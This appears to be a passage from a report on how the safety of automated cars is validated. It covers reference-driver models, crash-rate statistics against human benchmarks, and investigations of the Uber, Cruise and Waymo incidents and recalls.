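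Fitting a model to recordings of human drivers does not guarantee that it will drive like them. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) examined a model that helps an automated car predict what nearby drivers will do. The model assumes that drivers trade off a few goals, such as keeping up their speed, staying in lane and avoiding other vehicles. A learning method infers how much weight a driver gave to each goal from a recording of their driving.

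The researchers tried this on 5,581 lane changes recorded by drones above German motorways. The method failed to find weights for 2,302 of them. They put the other 3,279 fitted drivers back into the situations they had learned from and let them drive:

| What the fitted driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
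| Left the road | 15.0% |

In total, 41.7% crashed or left the road, although none of the human drivers had. The test was also as easy as possible, because each fitted driver faced a situation it had already learned from and knew exactly where the surrounding vehicles would go.

Nobody had proposed this model as a certification standard, so the result does not count against the UN models or NIEON, but it does show how an inaccurate model can appear accurate. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a path which ends in a collision may be only slightly to one side of the path the human took, so a check that measured only the average distance between the two paths would rate the model highly. They recommend checking first whether the model did the same thing as the human, and only then how closely it matched the human's gaps and timing.

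### What happens before the emergency

NIEON takes over from Waymo's software when an emergency begins, so it starts at the same speed and position as Waymo's car. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the emergency response, but the comparison therefore cannot show whether the car's earlier driving led to the emergency.

Suppose an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. Even a car that reacts in half a second needs 19 metres to stop from that speed. NIEON, the model human driver, also starts at 50 km/h, so it will hit the child too if there is no room to swerve. The car therefore does as well as the model human, even though a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

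In Chandler, the software's driving before an emergency also prevented more crashes than its emergency manoeuvres did. Excluding the three crashes from behind, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake in 36 cases. It avoided a crash in 20 of them by slowing down early or otherwise preventing an emergency, and in 12 by an emergency manoeuvre. RSS has rules for driving before an emergency, but NIEON does not.

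Counting collisions can make a more cautious car look worse. Kusano and colleagues describe a software update that increased simulated collisions with pedestrians in one group of scenarios. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. NIEON's results also changed, because the new version had altered the situation NIEON started from. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. This seems reasonable, but it relied on human judgement about good driving, which the pass mark could not replace.

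A car also affects traffic outside the original conflict. Waymo's collision count leaves out impacts that involve only the rear of its car, and the test does not estimate the risk that a sudden stop or swerve creates for other road users. The test therefore gives no credit for predictable driving, which reduces that risk.

Courtesy is even harder to include. In the road experiments in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), human drivers often changed lanes with less room than another UN rule, Regulation 171, requires. The drivers behind them often did not brake noticeably. They briefly accepted a short gap and let it grow again, more often than one would expect from either the UN distance or the fuzzy safety model. A reference driver that treats every short gap as a danger leaves out this ordinary cooperation.

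### The dispute over "competent and careful"

Supporters of reference drivers tend to read "careful and competent" narrowly. Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising risk in time and "competent" to mean handling a critical situation with great skill, so they prefer models built from the emergency responses of skilled drivers. They also warn against making the standard too cautious.

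In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) think that this kind of testing concentrates too much on collisions. A car can avoid collisions and still drive incompetently, for example by parking across two spaces. They list ten qualities of a good driver, including patience, anticipation, communication and coordination with others. For each type of scenario, they want testers to list what the car must be able to do, measure how well it does each task, and combine the results into a score.

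This covers much more of what people mean by good driving, but it brings back the problem that reference drivers were meant to avoid, because somebody has to list the behaviours. Reddy and colleagues say their own list is incomplete. They would take the passing scores from recordings of "optimal driving", so somebody must first decide which drivers were optimal. They had not yet tried the method in simulation.

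The UN has not chosen between the two views. The draft guidance for its 2026 rules on ADSs treats the competent and careful driver as a general standard of comparison that does not depend on any particular technology. The revised text listed by GlobalAutoRegs allows a manufacturer to use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Manufacturers that rely on data about human drivers must select and interpret it appropriately and allow for national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance was still on the working group's agenda at its October 2026 meeting in Sydney.

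This flexibility is understandable because neither of the models in Regulation 157 has proved good enough to impose on everyone, but it lets two manufacturers use different model humans. In the cut-in at 10 m/s, the Japanese model needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a crash, while a model that started braking 0.7 seconds sooner would need only 14. A car that crashes from 18 metres would therefore pass if compared with the Japanese model, which would also crash, but fail if compared with the faster one. An authority therefore has to examine the model human as closely as the car. Olleja and colleagues suggest testing such models on recorded crashes as well as near-crashes, because crashes show the limits of human ability.

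## Crash statistics from public roads

If automated cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, that is evidence of safety whatever rules the cars follow. This evidence doesn't require a model of a good driver, so nobody has to define a pedestrian, rank the traffic laws or decide how fast a careful driver would pass a row of parked vehicles. But the cars have to drive enough miles for a reliable comparison, and people have to agree on what counts as a crash and which human drivers to compare the cars with.

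### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, independent of earlier miles. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence against any *F* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest plausible *F* therefore satisfies (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*). Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *F*) is very close to −*F* when *F* is small, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

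*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this formula to American crash figures from 2013. The distances below for injuries and crashes come from the same formula.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

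A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Cars with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would still have a 45% chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

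In their paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 30 million miles as the minimum for showing that a car is as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion for showing that it is a thousand times safer. Their first figure is much lower than the RAND report's 275 million for two reasons. First, they assume one fatal accident per million hours at 30 mph, about three times the death rate in the RAND report. Second, 30 million miles is only the average distance between fatal accidents at that rate, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of covering it without one. For 95% confidence, the car would have to go three times as far without a fatal accident.

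*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares these estimates with others, including Volvo's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 50% improvement and RAND's that it would take 5 billion to show 20%. It objects that all of them rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection seems weak for the RAND figure, because a car with 20% fewer deaths would still record about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles. The objection doesn't apply to the RSS estimate, which doesn't use the bell curve.

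Nobody can drive this far before selling a first car. Regulators can therefore use death statistics to judge only cars they have already let onto the road, and every new company starts with no miles of its own.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* limit assumes a constant failure rate and independent failures. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the worked example in ISO 21448 uses the same assumptions. Real traffic doesn't fit them well. A company can accumulate what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "low value" miles on empty roads. Cars running the same software also have the same faults, so one unusual snowfall could cause failures across a whole fleet on the same morning.

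Suppose a car always crashes fatally in a situation that arises once every 50 million miles. That fault adds two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, yet the car has a 55% chance of driving 30 million miles without encountering that situation. Suppose instead that there are a hundred different fatal situations, each of which arises once every 10 billion miles. Together they add one fatal crash per 100 million miles, about the death rate for human drivers, but fixing the cause of any one crash removes only a hundredth of the danger.

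### Waymo's record

Waymo has published data on far more miles than any other operator. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police records and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

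| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact, so they understate the real uncertainty.

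The reduction differs greatly by type of crash. Human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

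An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87 to 99%.

Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined federal reports on 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened under manual control. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining crashes to the police, even counting the doubtful cases.

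Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Crashes with cyclists were the exception, at a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later and much larger count makes a real increase in injuries to cyclists unlikely.

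Insurance claims data don't depend on what people report to the police. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. But liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be to blame, so they would largely miss an automated car that was repeatedly hit from behind because it braked oddly.

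These studies are not fully independent. IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the operators wrote. Even so, police reports, airbag deployments and insurance claims have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that all three would show a large benefit that doesn't exist.

### The choice of human benchmark

The size of the benefit is less certain. IIHS and Waymo estimate similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but they calculate them from very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71, more than five times as many.

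The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time, and includes a correction for unreported injuries. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles against IIHS's 0.31, because it includes every alleged injury, while IIHS often left out people who complained of pain and went home. The reduction is 76% with the IIHS figures and 90% with Waymo's. Comparing Waymo's higher crash count with the lower IIHS benchmark would give only 47%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, but it shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. Some weighting towards busy districts is clearly right for a taxi service. Since the weighting matters this much, outsiders should check it, and Waymo publishes the data they would need.

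Underreporting matters less. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's correction assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

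Careless definitions can produce much larger errors. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to the federal government, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Most human drivers would never report such a bump, so comparing all of Waymo's collisions with police records would make its cars look much worse than they are. Another common mistake is to compare a fleet's crashes per mile with crashes per mile for the whole country. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would appear to crash 1.8 times as often. The correct measure for the comparison is the number of vehicles involved in crashes, divided by miles driven.

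An easy benchmark makes autonomous vehicles look safer. *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped driverless operation, estimates that human ride-hail drivers have one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. That is 11.8 per million miles, nearly three times the IIHS rate for all police-recorded crashes. The definitions and streets differ, so both figures may be accurate, but a company that could choose between them would have an incentive to use the higher one.

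A fair comparison also needs to match road type and time of day. The comparisons so far cover only surface streets, and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate test. The surface-street results can't be assumed to hold on freeways, because *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* found that human injury-crash rates on freeways vary about threefold between cities. Human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to *do time of day and day of week matter*, but the public mileage data Waymo uses for weighting are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do, the comparison understates their advantage. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower roads tend to produce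 milder injuries.

### Empty cars and remote staff

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect of empty cars on injury rates in the more serious crashes of all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% when the automated car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates.

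This doesn't undo the overall result. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and the 68% reduction IIHS found includes crashes without injuries. Exposing fewer people to crashes is also a benefit, although it would not count in a driving test.

Waymo's cars can request information from a remote human agent in confusing situations, so their crash rate reflects the software and the agents together. The published rate does not show how the cars would perform with fewer or less experienced agents. Federal reports don't help much, because they use one category for people who steer a car remotely and people who only advise it. Waymo files its driverless crashes as having no operator, while Cruise filed its own as having a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the crashes with no operator yields 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

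### Other companies and studies without mileage

No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but had no matching mileage from which to calculate a rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California filings to compare companies in San Francisco, but Cruise had then reported only about 750,000 driverless miles, and Waymo about a million. Its clearest finding was that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as ordinary human drivers.

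Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions from every operator into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

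In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. A car that caused others to hit it by braking abruptly would look safer by this ratio than it is. Jang checked how often the driverless cars were stationary when hit and found no sign of this problem, but the check is only indirect.

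The language model was less reliable at identifying which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because it relied on the operators' wording. Jang therefore used the contact records for that result. The data for "every operator" still come mostly from Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader definition.

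Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose study Jang summarises, used a matched case-control design, which pairs crashes of one kind with similar crashes of another and looks for differences. They compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automation to 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles. Accidents with automation were less likely in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The data include driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, and the study can't show which kind of automation caused the excess, so it is unclear whether this serious warning applies to driverless cars. The study also lacks mileage data, so the high figure for dawn could partly reflect how much the vehicles drove at dawn.

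### Whether anyone can measure deaths yet

The human drivers in the IIHS study were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is double the RAND rate, partly because the IIHS rate includes every vehicle in a crash. At the IIHS rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about one fatal crash. There were none, but drivers with the IIHS rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

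Human drivers would be expected to be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If a fleet had been in no more than one over that distance, whoever was at fault, its fatal crash rate would be lower than the human rate by a statistically significant margin, while two crashes would fall just short of significance. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a significant result in the areas where it drives, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. *high resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* already gives human rates for 50 American urban areas. A first answer on whether Waymo's rate is lower should therefore come soon, but a precise estimate will take billions more miles.

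### When the software changes

Most of these figures pool many versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means collecting the data again from the start, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. If they are right, a company that keeps updating that code will never finish collecting the data.

Suppose a software version stays in use for six weeks. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, the fleet would drive 24 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, it would have about 16 injury crashes. If the new version doubled that rate, there would be about 32, and the company would probably notice. But only 0.6 injury crashes with pedestrians would be expected over the same distance. If the new version doubled that rate, the expected number would rise to 1.2, and nobody could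 distinguish the increase from chance before the next version arrived.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data across software versions, and even across manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to find out whether a technology has helped so far, but certification concerns the version about to go on the road. The pooled record is indirect evidence about that version, since it shows that the company's way of developing and checking software has repeatedly produced safe cars.

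On that reading, the record is encouraging. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles and the same reduction after 271 million, so the latest 100 million miles must have gone about as well as the earlier ones. Restarting the mileage count from zero after every edit therefore seems too strict. But earlier results are weaker evidence when a company changes a lot at once, for example by replacing its sensors, entering a snowy city or cutting back its own testing.

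### What an average hides

Both comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe". Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, according to the RAND report. If drunk drivers cover only a small part of the mileage, sober drivers have a fatal-crash rate about 40% below the average. A car with a rate 30% below the average would then be more dangerous than a sober driver, and would probably fall short of the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. Waymo's reductions in injury crashes are well beyond that margin, but a weaker competitor's might not be.

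An overall fall in crashes can also hide a rise for one group. A fleet could cut injury crashes by 82%, from 1,000 to 180, while those involving wheelchair users rose from 2 to 6. Waymo guards against this for large groups by reporting figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, but comparable data on human drivers often don't exist for small groups. Teoh and colleagues had to drop scooters and similar devices from their comparison by crash type because police records did not identify them.

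Crash statistics leave out some harm. Waymo's comparison covers only crashes that involve contact with its own vehicle, to match police records. If one of its cars stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash isn't counted. Harm that involves no crash is also left out, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

Crash rates per mile also don't account for how many miles people travel. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%, but that arithmetic is wrong. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, removing one human-driven mile offsets about five and a half robotaxi miles. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk removes no human-driven miles, so it may add to total crashes even if the car is very safe.

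Crash counts give every crash in a category the same weight. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person along the road. In a table of injury crashes, this counts the same as a crash that leaves a passenger with a sore neck.

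## Accident investigations and recalls

Investigating a single accident can show why a car did what it did, which a crash rate can't. In the best-documented accidents involving automated cars, no part broke and the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, so investigators had to look for the fault in the specification.

Two American federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it doesn't assign blame and can't order anyone to act. NHTSA can require a recall. A recall usually means new software for an automated car, rather than the replacement part an ordinary car would get, and the maker has to file a public report on what the old software did wrong. Companies rarely publish their driving rules, so these reports are among the few places where outsiders can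 read any of those rules.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental ADS built by Uber was driving through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

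| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
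| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recorded movements and from the goal that objects with its label usually have. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the recorded movements and started again. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. The woman's label kept changing as she crossed the road, so the software repeatedly discarded the movements that showed she was crossing.

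The software assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still infer from someone's movements that they were crossing, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave that label to the woman in the crash. According to an NTSB document quoted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

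The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not notify the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car was programmed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

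Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how fast it could build up, so that reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits for the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when those 1.2 seconds began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from 43 mph. With full braking and no delay, the car would therefore have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed.

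An earlier prediction would have made hard braking unnecessary. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. At the car's speed, it would travel about 80 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop at a gentle 2.5 m/s².

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. But Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's weaknesses, and the NTSB also faulted the company for doing little to keep operators attentive. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of operators. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving.

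After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's recorded movements when the object's label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. The woman had crossed from a median with a brick path that looked like a walkway, beside signs telling people not to cross, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

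### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Uber's specification left something out. Cruise's car had a rule for the situation it was in, and the rule made the accident worse.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

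Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may cause a second crash and can block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had already complained about driverless cars doing this. In July 2023, Streetsblog California (2023) quoted the head of the city's police officers' association on unresponsive cars that would not clear the road.

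Cruise's software chose its response according to the type of collision. It classified this one as a side impact, which called for pulling over. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to review the accident, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track her as a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

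Almost anyone would agree that the rule needs an exception so that the car doesn't move when someone may be under it. This exception is much easier to agree to than to think of while reading a list of responses to collisions. It is also hard to implement, because sensors aimed outwards at traffic have a poor view of the ground beneath the car.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. A fleet would have a 61% chance of driving that far without such a collision at the higher rate, and a 95% chance at the lower rate. More road testing on the same scale would probably not have found the fault.

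Regulators were slow to learn about the dragging. Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day and played them a video of the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had relied on the video to explain the accident and had not mentioned the dragging. A poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out as well. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

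The omission was a safety problem as well as an honesty problem. An official who knew only about the first impact would reasonably have blamed the human driver who caused it and had no reason to ask what Cruise's cars do after a crash. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet was still driving with the same rule.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. This is among the clearest rules in traffic law. In the style of the formal rules for German motorways, it might read: *Always: if the car has stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, it stays stopped until the arm is back in.* A camera on the bus is enough to check compliance.

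Waymo's cars nevertheless broke this law repeatedly. The school district in Austin, Texas, filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the district's lawyer wrote that one car drove past while a student was still in the road.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The rule had not caused this before the release.

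The software had put the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped, and the fix corrected this. The conflict resembles the one between blocking the road and crossing a solid line to pass a delivery van, except that here nobody doubts that staying stopped should take priority.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's own monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
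| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo's monitoring found the fault, but the federal inquiry began with a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

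The recall report attributes 12 citations to the conflict between the two rules. Austin alone had filmed 19 violations by then. Either at least seven of those had another cause or Waymo had not traced them to the conflict, which was an early sign that one fix might not be enough.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations after Waymo gave notice on 5 November that updates were in place. These violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it and those cars may have been running the old software. The later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars, and two or three more violations followed. Austin's total reached 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued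 25 tickets by March.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's error. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The recall had corrected the ranking of two rules, but it could not prevent this mistake, because the car let a human's wrong answer override its correct decision to wait. Standards for these assistants differ widely between companies, according to US senator Ed Markey's letter to NHTSA (Markey, 2026).

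NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into 2,895 cars is a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the agency's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. About three-quarters of Austin's 25 cases came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents that happened elsewhere, happened later, or drew no ticket. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

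The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The recall may have removed one fault and left others that produce the same illegal manoeuvre. Either way, the cars kept breaking the law after the company had reported the problem as solved.

### Blocking ambulances and fire engines

An incident in Austin shows why there is a rule against holding up priority vehicles. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer got into the car and moved it within two minutes. Officials told the Texas Tribune that the delay did not significantly affect the response. The city had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including cars that blocked traffic or ignored police directions.

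On 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that NHTSA planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

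The letter calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The repair depends on the cause. If the specification never covered a road full of fire hoses, someone has to write the missing rule, perhaps with help from firefighters. If a camera can't pick out a flare, the car needs better sensors or training data.

Police can often move a stuck car, as they did in Austin, but Morrison does not accept that as a solution. He said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

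Stopping the cars from blocking ambulances could also bring back the school-bus fault. The obvious repair is to make the cars quicker to move out of the way, but in front of school buses they moved when they should have waited. If an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo car that is waiting for a school bus while children cross, the car has to let the ambulance through without driving into the children's path, perhaps by edging to the side. Neither the ambulance rule nor the school-bus rule produces that behaviour alone, so engineers changing the response to ambulances would need to rerun every school-bus test.

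### Missing, misjudged and untested rules

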